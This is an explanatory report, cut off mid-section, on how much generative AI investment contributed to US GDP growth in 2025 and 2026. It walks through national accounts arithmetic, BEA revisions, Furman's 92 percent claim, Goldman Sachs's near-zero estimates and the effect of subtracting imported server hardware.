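# Whether generative AI investment contributed measurably to US economic growth

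## What does it mean for AI spending to add to GDP growth?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material. Its use spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Training and running this software takes many specialized chips, and US technology companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, software and data centers, the buildings that hold the computers. Economists disagree about how much of US economic growth that spending explains. For 2025, published estimates range from "basically zero" to 92 percent. Most of the estimates use the same official tables, and much of the disagreement comes from which lines people add up and what they mean by "explains."

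### How GDP counts spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a given period. For the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a federal statistical agency, computes it as part of the national accounts. The familiar version adds up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other categories already include purchases of foreign goods, and GDP covers only domestic production.

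In GDP statistics, "investment" means purchases of newly produced buildings, equipment and software, along with research, new housing and changes in inventories. Buying a stake in a company does not count. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). That money entered US GDP only if and when OpenAI, or someone who later received it, spent it on something newly made in the country.

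Adding up each producer's value added gives the same total. A producer's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs it bought from others. Suppose a builder sells a data center hall for $100 million after buying $60 million of steel, concrete and wiring from American suppliers. The builder's value added is $40 million. If the suppliers bought nothing from anyone else, theirs is $60 million, and the two together equal the price of the finished hall. The steel is an intermediate input, something a business buys and uses up in production, and GDP does not count it separately because the price of the hall already includes it.

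BEA breaks down GDP growth both by type of spending and by industry. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) attributed growth of 2.2 percent to consumer spending, investment and exports. By industry, the largest contributors to that growth were real estate, information, durable goods manufacturing and finance.

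Carpinelli and colleagues trace how AI enters these tables at several points. Building a data center counts as investment, and so does the research that goes into a chip or a model. Servers that cross the border are imports or exports. Once the data center is running, its owner's sales of computing add to the owner's value added. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption. But when a bank rents computing to run a model, the rental is an intermediate input, which counts toward GDP only through whatever the bank sells.

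### Growth rates and revisions

Headline growth figures refer to real GDP, which is GDP after BEA has removed the effect of rising prices. In the United States, quarterly growth is also reported as an annualized rate, which is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Real GDP grew at an annualized 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so the economy was about 1.06 percent larger than in the previous quarter (1.0106 to the fourth power is about 1.043).

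Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter one year earlier, and it varies much less than the annualized rate. In the last quarter of 2025, which included a 43-day federal government shutdown, year-on-year growth was 2.0 percent, according to June 2026 data from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The annualized rate for the same quarter was 0.5 percent, and both figures are correct. The year-on-year rate is close to the average of the latest four annualized rates, which were −0.6, 3.8, 4.4 and 0.5 percent.

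Those four numbers have since changed. BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter, about a month apart, and then reopens roughly five years of figures for revision each fall. BEA (2026) explains that it does this to add fuller source data that did not exist when it made the earlier estimates, and to improve its methods. The 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. Economists call the release a figure comes from its data vintage.

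| Quarter | Latest vintage, annualized growth (%) | Earlier vintage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 2025 Q2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2025 Q3 | about 4 | 4.4 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2026 Q1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2026 Q3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The latest figures for 2026 come from BEA's September release and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on November 25. Those for 2025 come from a chart of BEA data by the Axios reporter Courtenay Brown in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), except the Q3 figure of about 4 percent, which is calculated from the year-on-year dollar changes in FRED and the growth rates of the other quarters. In the right-hand column, the figures through 2026 Q1 date from April 2026, and the last two are BEA's previous estimates.

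Estimates of GDP growth for a single quarter can change substantially. BEA first put 2026 Q1 growth at 2.0 percent in April, then lowered it to 1.6 percent and raised it to 2.1 percent by June, according to Paul Wiseman's Associated Press article *US economy expanded at solid 2.1% pace in January-March* (2026). In September, BEA raised it again to 2.5 percent. The 4.3 percent estimate for 2026 Q3 may also change, since BEA's third estimate is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

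### Contributions and shares

Economists measure how much each category of spending mattered by splitting the GDP growth rate into percentage-point contributions that add up to the total. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. A category that makes up 2 percent of GDP and grows 35 percent contributes about 0.7 percentage points. Consumer spending, which is around 70 percent of GDP, contributes the same amount by growing 1 percent. A fairly small category can therefore matter a lot to growth when it expands as fast as computer equipment has.

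The share of growth is the contribution divided by the growth rate. With growth of 2.2 percent, as in 2026 Q2, a contribution of 0.7 points is a share of 32 percent. With growth of 4.3 percent, it is 16 percent. In 2025 Q4, when the economy grew only 0.2 percent, the same 0.7 points would be 350 percent of growth. The share would exceed 100 percent because other categories shrank, which made their contributions negative and left total growth close to zero. A share therefore depends as much on how the rest of the economy did as on AI spending. This also applies to the 92 percent claim, which is a share for the first half of 2025.

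Shares above 100 percent occur in practice. In the figures that Carpinelli and colleagues used, private fixed investment (business investment plus housing, without inventories) grew at 7.1 percent in 2025 Q1. Information technology contributed 7.6 points, more than the total, because spending on housing and on business structures fell. Those 7.6 points are a contribution to investment growth. The contribution to GDP growth was far smaller because investment is only a fraction of GDP, so anyone quoting a contribution has to specify which kind of growth they mean.

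AI's share of GDP growth is its contribution divided by total growth, and revisions can change both numbers. BEA's growth figures for the first half of 2025 averaged 1.6 percent in the earlier vintage and average about 2 percent in the latest one. An unrevised contribution of one percentage point would therefore have fallen from about 63 percent of growth to about 49 percent, even with no change in spending. BEA also revises contributions. Wiseman reported that the amount imports subtracted from 2026 Q1 growth fell from 2.59 points to 1.49 points between one estimate and the next, a change of 1.1 points that is larger than many of the AI contributions economists debate.

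Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. If companies spend $400 billion on data centers this year and $400 billion next year, at unchanged prices, the spending counts toward next year's GDP but adds nothing to next year's growth. If they cut back to $300 billion, data centers subtract from growth, even though they are still one of the largest construction programs in the country. A milder slowdown occurred in 2025, when spending on information technology grew at annualized rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Companies were spending more in the third quarter than in the first, but that spending's contribution to investment growth had dropped from 7.6 percentage points to 1.3.

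Growth then picked up again. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 39.9 percent annualized pace in 2026 Q1. In June, Michael Reid, an economist at RBC Capital Markets, called that "not a sustainable path" and expected data center investment to lose momentum. It had not done so by the summer. Equipment investment rose at a 37.4 percent pace in 2026 Q3, with software up 9.6 percent, according to the first estimate reported in Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

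### What the companies spend, and on what

The figures in headlines are usually company totals. The largest technology companies spent about $245 billion on capital investment in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Most of this comes from the hyperscalers, the largest builders and operators of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

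For comparison, US GDP was running at an annual rate of $29.8 trillion at the end of 2024 and $31.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the first estimates in the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026), a congressional summary. The 2024 spending was about 0.8 percent of GDP, and the 2025 spending, at an annual rate of at least $367 billion, was about 1.2 percent. Only the increase counts toward growth, and it was some $120 billion, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out every other company's purchases of computers and software and assumes that all the extra money bought American goods at steady prices. But it gives the order of magnitude, which is tenths of a percentage point, or perhaps a full point, in an economy that has lately grown by about 2 percent a year.

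AI spending goes to data center buildings and land, servers, and networking equipment, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve. AI chips are the most expensive item. AI data centers also need denser power supply and heavier cooling than ordinary ones, which adds to the cost. Companies include land in their spending totals, but GDP excludes it because nobody produced it.

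Company totals have other problems as a measure of AI investment in the United States. They include spending that has nothing to do with AI. Hyperscalers also run websites, databases and file storage for other businesses, and Carpinelli and colleagues think these services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. The companies do not publish a split. The totals also cover the whole world. Most estimates put about half of global data center capacity in the United States, but much of the rest is in China and belongs to Chinese firms, so that figure does not show how much American companies build abroad. Hyperscalers also increasingly lease data centers that other companies have built, and Soto and colleagues warn that the totals may therefore understate the build-out.

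The national accounts solve the geographical problem, since they cover investment inside the United States, but they have no line for AI. Analysts instead use categories that roughly match it, usually computers, software and data center buildings, and call the result AI-related investment. BEA's line for computers and peripheral equipment, for instance, includes both the servers in a new data center and the laptops in an accountant's office. Much of the hardware is imported, so analysts also distinguish the gross contribution from the net contribution, which subtracts imported AI equipment.

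### Three different questions

"How much did AI add to growth?" can be a question about arithmetic. An analyst chooses which spending categories to count, takes their percentage-point contributions to GDP growth from BEA's tables, adds them up, and decides how to treat imports. Carpinelli and colleagues use this method, which they call a "mechanical accounting perspective". Two careful analysts can still get different results, but they can find out why by comparing the categories they counted and how they treated imports.

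The question can also mean how much lower GDP would have been if companies had not invested so heavily in AI. The contributions in the national accounts do not settle that. Without the boom, some of the electricians, transformers and borrowed money would have gone to other projects, so GDP would have been lower by less than the accounts imply. Economists call this crowding out. On the other hand, the boom raised share prices, and shareholders who feel richer tend to spend more, a wealth effect that appears in the accounts as ordinary consumption. Housing investment fell in six of the seven quarters to 2026 Q3. High mortgage rates are the usual explanation, but the accounts cannot show whether data centers helped keep rates high. When a newspaper reports that AI accounted for most of growth, many readers infer that the country would otherwise have been close to recession, but the figure is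 usually an accounting contribution, which does not show what would have happened without the investment.

Third, AI may add to growth through productivity, if people who use it produce more per hour of work. This has little to do with the other two. A data center adds to investment as its owner builds and equips it, even if the machines then sit idle. A law firm in Ohio that drafts contracts faster with a chatbot may raise output per hour without any construction in the United States, since the model could be running in Ireland. The timing also differs. Construction enters GDP immediately, whereas Soto and colleagues point out that gains from earlier widely used technologies came years after the investment.

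## Where did the claim come from that AI produced almost all US growth in early 2025?

The claim comes from a September 27, 2025 post on X by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. Furman wrote that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year. He calculated that GDP excluding those categories grew at an annualized rate of 0.1 percent, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*.

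The claim became broader as it spread. Furman had named categories from the national accounts, but the headline of that Fortune article replaced them with "data centers." In 2026, a magazine article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond attributed nearly 92 percent of growth to "AI investments." According to Carpinelli and colleagues, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the AI boom was driving "most, possibly all" of recent growth. Furman had added that the economy would probably have grown by more than 0.1 percent without the boom.

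### The gross method

Furman got his 92 percent figure with the gross method, adding up the contributions BEA's tables list for the chosen investment categories, counting imported equipment in full, and dividing the total by GDP growth.

In *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), published two days before Furman's post, BEA reported that growth averaged 1.6 percent over the first two quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that information processing equipment and software contributed 7.6 and 4.5 points to the growth of private fixed investment in those quarters. In the first quarter, fixed investment grew 7.1 percent and contributed 1.21 points to GDP growth, according to BEA (2025), so each percent of investment growth added about 0.17 points. At that rate, the two categories contributed about 1.3 points to GDP growth in the first quarter and about 0.8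 points in the second. The average is a little over 1 point, which is about 65 percent of 1.6.

That is well short of 92 percent, possibly because Furman used older growth figures. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025), which came out in July, gave growth rates of −0.5 and 3.0 percent for the first two quarters, an average of about 1.3 percent. A contribution of 1.2 points would be 92 percent of that growth and leave 0.1 percent for everything else.

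If he used the September figures, his share implies a contribution of about 1.5 percentage points, more than other analysts found for the same half-year. He could have reached a number that high by subtracting inflation-adjusted dollar amounts from real GDP instead of using BEA's contributions to growth. BEA states those amounts in 2017 prices, which gives extra weight to computers because they have since become cheaper relative to most other things. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, calculated a gross share of 70 percent for the same period.

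### The other well-known estimates

The research firm Renaissance Macro made the comparison before Furman did. On July 30, 2025, it posted on X that AI capital spending, "which we define as information processing equipment plus software," had added more to GDP growth so far that year than consumer spending had. Fortune covered the post in Lichtenberg's *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (2025) and later clarified the headline. Renaissance Macro was comparing contributions to growth, not total spending, and the contribution from households was unusually small.

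Consumer spending's contribution to GDP growth fell from 2.61 percentage points at the end of 2024 to 0.42 points in the first quarter of 2025. Ma (2025) writes in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* that Americans were nervous about their jobs and the economy during President Trump's trade war.

BEA's revisions weakened the comparison. BEA first estimated that consumer spending grew 1.4 percent in the second quarter (CME Group, 2025), but by late September it had raised that figure to 2.5 percent. On the revised figures, consumer spending contributed an average of 1.05 percentage points to growth in the first half, about as much as information processing equipment and software. In the third quarter it contributed 2.4 points, much more than the technology categories.

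J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 points to growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. That is about 69 percent of the 1.6 percent growth that BEA reported in September. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* made a similar comparison using the same spending categories, which it described as "essentially AI and AI-adjacent investments." J.P. Morgan's analysts were more cautious than the people who quoted them. They expected the effect on growth to be less dramatic than the investment boom, because much of the money goes to imported technology.

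Rubinton and Patro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, then extended the calculation to the third quarter in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. They counted research and development and data centers along with hardware and software. According to Signal Briefing's *The AI-GDP measurement gap* (2026), these categories contributed 1.30 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 but only 0.48 in the third, and averaged 0.97 over the three quarters. That implies about 1.13 points in the second quarter.

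Rubinton and Patro also compared the boom with the dot-com years, from the mid-1990s to 2000, when companies invested heavily in computers and network equipment for the early internet. Information technology contributed 0.81 points to growth in 2000, slightly less than the AI boom's 0.97 points. Bloomberg reporters similarly found, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), that information processing equipment and software had made their biggest contribution to growth in decades, roughly matching the late 1990s.

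### Dividing by a small number

A contribution of 1.2 percentage points is 92 percent of growth when the economy grows 1.3 percent, but only 35 percent when it grows 3.4 percent. The table shows how much this matters by dividing the St. Louis Fed estimates by the growth rates that BEA was reporting at the time.

| Period | AI-related contribution (points) | GDP growth (%) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
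| 2025 Q1 | 1.30 | −0.6 | not meaningful |
| 2025 Q2 | about 1.13 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.48 | 4.3 | 11% |
| First half of 2025 | about 1.22 | 1.6 | 76% |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 | 2.5 | 39% |

Measuring only the first half of 2025 gives AI investment an especially high share of US growth. Adding one more quarter cuts that share almost in half, partly because AI investment grew more slowly, but mostly because the economy grew faster.

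Comparing shares of growth also exaggerates the difference between the AI and dot-com booms. Information technology contributed 0.81 percentage points in 2000, about 20 percent of that year's roughly 4 percent growth. AI's share in 2025 was 39 percent, about twice as large, but its contribution in percentage points was only about a fifth larger. The rest of the difference in shares comes from slower overall growth in 2025.

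Even a small contribution can be a large share of growth when total growth is low. Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated in August 2025 that AI spending had added half a percentage point to growth in the first half of the year (Fortune, 2025). They put total growth at 1.1 percent, so AI spending accounted for about 45 percent of it.

Shares of growth can also add up to more than 100 percent, because some parts of the economy reduce growth. In the first half of 2025, those were housing, business structures, inventories, exports and government spending. In BEA's September figures, consumer spending accounted for about 66 percent of growth in that period, and health care services, which are part of consumer spending, accounted for about 27 percent on their own. If technology investment accounted for 92 percent, it and consumer spending together made up 158 percent.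 An analyst can therefore truthfully report that any one of the large positive items made up a big part of growth.

### The rush to beat tariffs

Trade also made growth hard to measure in early 2025. Importers rushed to bring goods into the country before new tariffs raised their cost. Goods imports rose at an annualized rate of 52 percent in the first quarter and fell at a rate of 35 percent in the second. These are BEA's September 2025 figures for contributions to growth, in percentage points:

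| Category | 2025 Q1 | 2025 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| Business equipment | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Business structures | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Housing | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Inventories | 2.58 | −3.44 | −0.43 |
| Exports | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Imports | −4.70 | 5.03 | 0.17 |
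| Government | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Imports by themselves should not lower GDP. If a retailer imports a container of televisions and stores them in a warehouse, inventories rise by as much as imports do, and the two cancel out. In the first quarter of 2025, however, imports subtracted 4.70 percentage points from growth and inventories added only 2.58. Some of the remaining goods went straight to businesses and households, and some probably did not show up in the spending data until later. In the second quarter, imports added to growth and inventories subtracted from it.

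AI's share of growth in the first quarter can't be calculated sensibly because GDP fell. Averaging the first two quarters removes most, though perhaps not all, of the distortion. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, attributes the strong growth in both the second and third quarters to the swing in trade, and puts average growth over the first three quarters at 2.5 percent. If the trade explanation is right, a period that ends in June leaves out part of the rebound, which makes growth look weaker than it was and AI's share look larger.

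### Office computers, photocopiers and software

The categories also cover much more than AI. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley (2026), an economist at the Dutch bank ING, considers information processing equipment too broad a measure because it includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. He prefers to count only computers, peripheral equipment and software.

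Investment in information processing equipment other than computers and peripherals grew at an annualized 42.5 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. It supplied 2.4 of the 7.6 percentage points that information processing equipment and software contributed to investment growth, or almost a third. Some of this other equipment was networking gear for data centers, but the category also includes hospital scanners. Investment in it then shrank at rates of 12.7 and 13.7 percent in the next two quarters, while computer purchases kept growing fast. That looks more like businesses buying early to avoid tariffs than like an AI boom. If so, the tariff rush raised the contribution credited to AI while also disrupting the growth rate.

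Office computers, which BEA counts together with servers, are probably a smaller problem, because a firm that replaces its laptops at the same pace as the year before adds nothing to growth. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for the vast majority of the recent increase in computer purchases, which seems reasonable given how fast the large technology companies have been expanding.

That assumption is harder to make about software, which includes payroll systems, databases and every other program that businesses buy or write for themselves. Companies invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware, so moderate growth in software can add as much to investment growth as very fast growth in servers. In the second quarter of 2025, software grew at an annualized 26.6 percent and supplied 3.3 of the 4.5 points that the categories contributed to investment growth. Knightley counts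 nearly all the growth in software as AI and acknowledges that this probably overstates the result.

Businesses were also buying more software every year long before ChatGPT. S&P Global tried to allow for this by counting only spending above the 2011–2022 trend on software, information processing equipment, research and development, and the construction of data centers and power facilities. On this measure, GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than if that spending had stayed on trend. The gross method has no such baseline, so it counts all growth in its categories as AI's contribution, including growth that would have looked ordinary in 2015.

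Choosing narrower categories changes the result only modestly, at least recently. Knightley calculated that all information processing equipment, software and data center construction made up a gross share of 50.2 percent of year-on-year growth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 44 percent for only computers, peripherals and software. Over the previous four quarters, the shares averaged 46.6 and 43.3 percent.

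Furman's categories include photocopiers but not data center buildings, although the Fortune headline referred to data centers. Leaving out the buildings hardly affects the total, because the equipment inside them is the expensive part. J.P. Morgan put data center construction at an annual rate of $40 billion in June 2025, $9 billion more than a year earlier. That increase is about 0.03 percent of GDP.

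### The size of the demand

The investment boom was still real. After adjusting for prices, purchases of computers and peripheral equipment grew at annualized rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. In dollar terms, investment in information processing equipment and software grew faster in the first quarter than at any time since IBM launched its personal computers in the 1980s, according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

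Evidence from individual companies also suggests that AI was behind much of the increase. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* compared firms it classed as positive about AI with other firms. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew roughly 25 percentage points faster at the AI-positive firms, whereas in 2023 it had grown more slowly. This does not prove that AI caused the difference, since successful technology companies may be both more optimistic and more able to spend. But it fits the view that a broad category like "software" was growing quickly mainly because of AI.

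So the gross figures are a reasonable guide to growth in American demand for AI equipment, but it is a mistake to treat that demand as American production. Karen Dynan, another Harvard economist, was careful to say that AI had been the main driver of growth in 2025 "in a mechanical sense." Platypus Economics, a newsletter, later used an accounting breakdown to attribute more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, but cautioned that this did not show what would have happened without it.

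Even as accounting, the claim is incomplete because it leaves out imports. If a company in Virginia buys a $3 million rack of servers assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese chips, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP, though the gross method counts all $3 million. Economists at Goldman Sachs have argued that once imports are subtracted, AI investment added almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

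## Does subtracting imported hardware reduce the contribution to zero?

Subtracting imports removes most of AI investment's gross contribution to growth, and some calculations for 2025 leave nothing. The reasoning is mostly sound, but these calculations can subtract too much and leave out spending that counts toward growth.

### An imported server in the accounts

The Virginia company's $3 million rack leaves GDP unchanged because it is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Counting value added gives the same result because the rack was made abroad. The purchase creates American value added only for the firms that ship, sell and install it.

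The amounts also cancel if the rack first goes into inventories, but the timing can be misleading. Suppose a distributor imports it in December and sells it in February. The national accounts record the import in the fourth quarter and move the rack from inventories to business investment in the first. Someone who looks only at business investment and imports will see $3 million of new spending in the first quarter and no import to subtract.

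Americans supply much of what a data center needs besides servers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated the cost of putting one server rack into service in a US data center. The rack holds 72 AI chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, and the estimate averages figures from several industry sources. The last column shows how much would count toward US GDP if the server came entirely from abroad and everything else were American.

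| Item | Cost ($ million) | Counts toward US GDP ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 0 |
| Electrical systems | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Liquid cooling and other climate control | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Building | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Land | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | about 4.5 | about 1.4 |

The server accounts for two-thirds of the cost, which leaves about $1.5 million. Subtracting land, which is not a produced good, leaves about $1.4 million, or 31 cents of each dollar spent. This probably still overstates the domestic share, because some transformers and chillers are imported too. If half the money for electrical and cooling systems went to foreign suppliers, the domestic part would be about $0.9 million, a fifth of the total. The server's share may also be larger. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* cites a Wall Street Journal report that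 computing components account for up to three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center.

Only an increase in spending adds to growth. An operator that installs 1,000 of these racks one year and 1,500 the next raises its spending by $2.25 billion. Based on the figures in the table, about $0.7 billion of that is extra American output.

So the imported server explains a cut of roughly 70 to 80 percent in the contribution. Getting from there to zero takes further assumptions.

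### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, is the best-known advocate of the low figure. He said in an interview for the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets*, aired on January 8, 2026, that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* quotes his explanation that much of the investment "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP," but contributes little to US GDP.

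Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs told The Washington Post in February that the popular account was "a very intuitive story" and that this may have kept people from looking at the numbers more closely.

Goldman had already written in September 2025 that AI was adding only about 0.1 percentage points a year to officially measured growth, according to Fortune (2025). "Basically zero" seems to be a rounded version of a similar finding. The bank's calculations for 2026 show how hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment can add only a tenth of a point to growth.

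The first step is to estimate how much AI investment takes place in the United States. In Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), Briggs puts it at $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Briggs's team started with the $794 billion that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend worldwide in 2026, subtracted what those companies were already spending in 2022, used the locations of announced projects to remove foreign construction, and added spending by other companies. Two separate checks, one using government investment data, also produced estimates just under $600 billion.

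In a report of August 10, 2026, Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, also at Goldman, estimated how much of that money counts toward GDP. According to a Chinese summary, 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026), AI spending equals about 2 percent of GDP, but its direct contribution in the official statistics is only about 0.5 percent, or roughly $160 billion. They attribute the gap to imports, which account for most of the spending, and to the treatment of part of the rest as intermediate inputs. The counted share, about a quarter, is in line with the rack example, where the domestic part was between a fifth and a third.

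The growth figure is smaller still because the 0.5 percent built up over several years. If Rindels and Mericle, like Briggs, measured AI spending from a 2022 baseline, the contribution rose from zero to 0.5 percent of GDP in four years, or a little over 0.1 points a year. They estimate 0.1 points for 2026. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) quotes their view that commentators have exaggerated both AI's contribution to growth and how much other activity it displaces.

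Goldman has published several other figures, which answer different questions:

| Published | Year of growth | What the figure covers | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2025 | AI investment | "basically zero" |
| August and September 2026 | 2026 | Measured GDP | 0.1 |
| August 2026 | 2026 | Measured GDP plus uncounted AI investment and AI-related exports | 0.3 |
| August 2026 | 2026 | The 0.3 points after indirect effects, such as displaced spending and higher share prices | 0.1 |
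| November 2026 | 2027 | AI spending without semiconductors | 0.2 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | AI spending with semiconductors | 0.6 |

News reports in November 2026 quoted both 0.1 and 0.2 points as Goldman's current view. The 0.2 is a forecast for 2027 that the bank issued on November 11. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), the forecast leaves out investment in semiconductors, which Goldman thinks the official statistics undercount. With semiconductors, the forecast is 0.6 points.

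The 0.1 percentage point figure is older. It is the August estimate for 2026, which Hatzius repeated in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), released on September 8, as AI's "net contribution to measured US GDP growth." 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*, a Taiwanese article published on November 21, presents 0.1 as the bank's latest assessment, but its numbers match the August and September statements, so it is probably repeating them.

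The November forecast also uses a larger spending total. Goldman expected annualized spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion a year later. Those are year-end rates and may cover more kinds of spending than the $581 billion, which is for all of 2026.

### Where the hardware comes from

Trade data support the claim that AI investment depends heavily on imports. For *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, had a large language model sort the product codes in US trade statistics by how closely each relates to building and running AI infrastructure. He found that the closely related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Their share was 15 percent in 2023, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist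 (2026). Imports of these products grew 73 percent over the two years, while all other imports grew 3 percent.

About half of the AI-related imports are computer hardware. The other half includes electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and materials such as refined copper. Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of the total. Taiwan supplies mostly chips and other computer parts, while Mexico supplies a wider range that includes power and cooling equipment. China's share has fallen below 10 percent, less than Vietnam's or Thailand's, as Horwich (2026) reports in *Much more than microchips*, the Minneapolis Fed's summary of the research.

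Tariffs did little to slow this trade. Exemptions covered about 69 percent of the AI-related imports, which faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for other goods.

Waugh also estimated that the 2025 goods deficit of $1.2 trillion would have been about $194 billion smaller if AI-related trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). That difference, about 0.6 percent of GDP, is $265 billion of extra imports minus $71 billion of extra exports.

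Waugh's method sorts imports by product and cannot identify who buys them. Copper that ends up in house wiring counts as AI-related, as does a server that a hospital buys to store patient records, so the totals include some trade unrelated to AI. But Waugh got similar results with different instructions to the model and with a simpler method that used no model. The timing also supports the method, since AI-related and other imports grew at nearly the same pace until early 2024 and then diverged sharply.

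Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board note *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, give a more dramatic figure of about 90 percent for the foreign share of high-tech equipment. They divide total high-tech imports by total high-tech investment and do not trace where individual companies bought their machines. Households buy some of these imports and companies re-export others, so the true foreign share of what American businesses install is probably lower. In the introduction, they also attribute the 90 percent to East Asia, but their calculation covers imports from every country, and Waugh found that Mexico supplies as much as Taiwan.

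The note is mainly about the current account, which records a country's trade with the rest of the world and cross-border income such as dividends and interest. Using US data from 1993 to 2019, Fiori and colleagues estimated what usually happens when technical progress makes new equipment cheaper and more powerful, which benefits only the companies that buy it. After a typical advance of this kind, investment rose by about 2 percent over the first year. The current account deficit widened by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters, compared with an average deficit of 3 percent. They expect the effect to be stronger this time, because a few countries make most of the key parts, and to last longer if companies keep raising their spending.

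The same estimates show US output rising by about half a percent as companies put the new equipment to work, so past investment booms both widened the deficit and raised output. Hatzius was talking about the spending, not what the machines later produce, and the data end before the AI boom began, so this does not refute him. But it is a good reason not to treat a wider deficit as lost output.

### When subtracting imports goes too far

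Imports of AI equipment did not reduce American production, because investment includes the same machines that are subtracted as imports. News reports nevertheless often describe imports as pulling growth down. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, for example, says that net imports of AI equipment "shaved" 0.61 percentage points off growth in the last quarter of 2025.

By this accounting, a fully imported server's contribution cannot fall below zero unless the buyer paid for it by cutting purchases from American producers. The August Goldman report allows for this crowding out in theory, but import figures cannot show whether it happened.

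A second problem is matching the right imports to the right investment. Import statistics sort computers by type and do not show who bought them. An imported laptop that a student buys counts as consumption, but it is also in the computer import total. If an analyst subtracts that whole total from business investment, the student's laptop reduces the contribution credited to AI.

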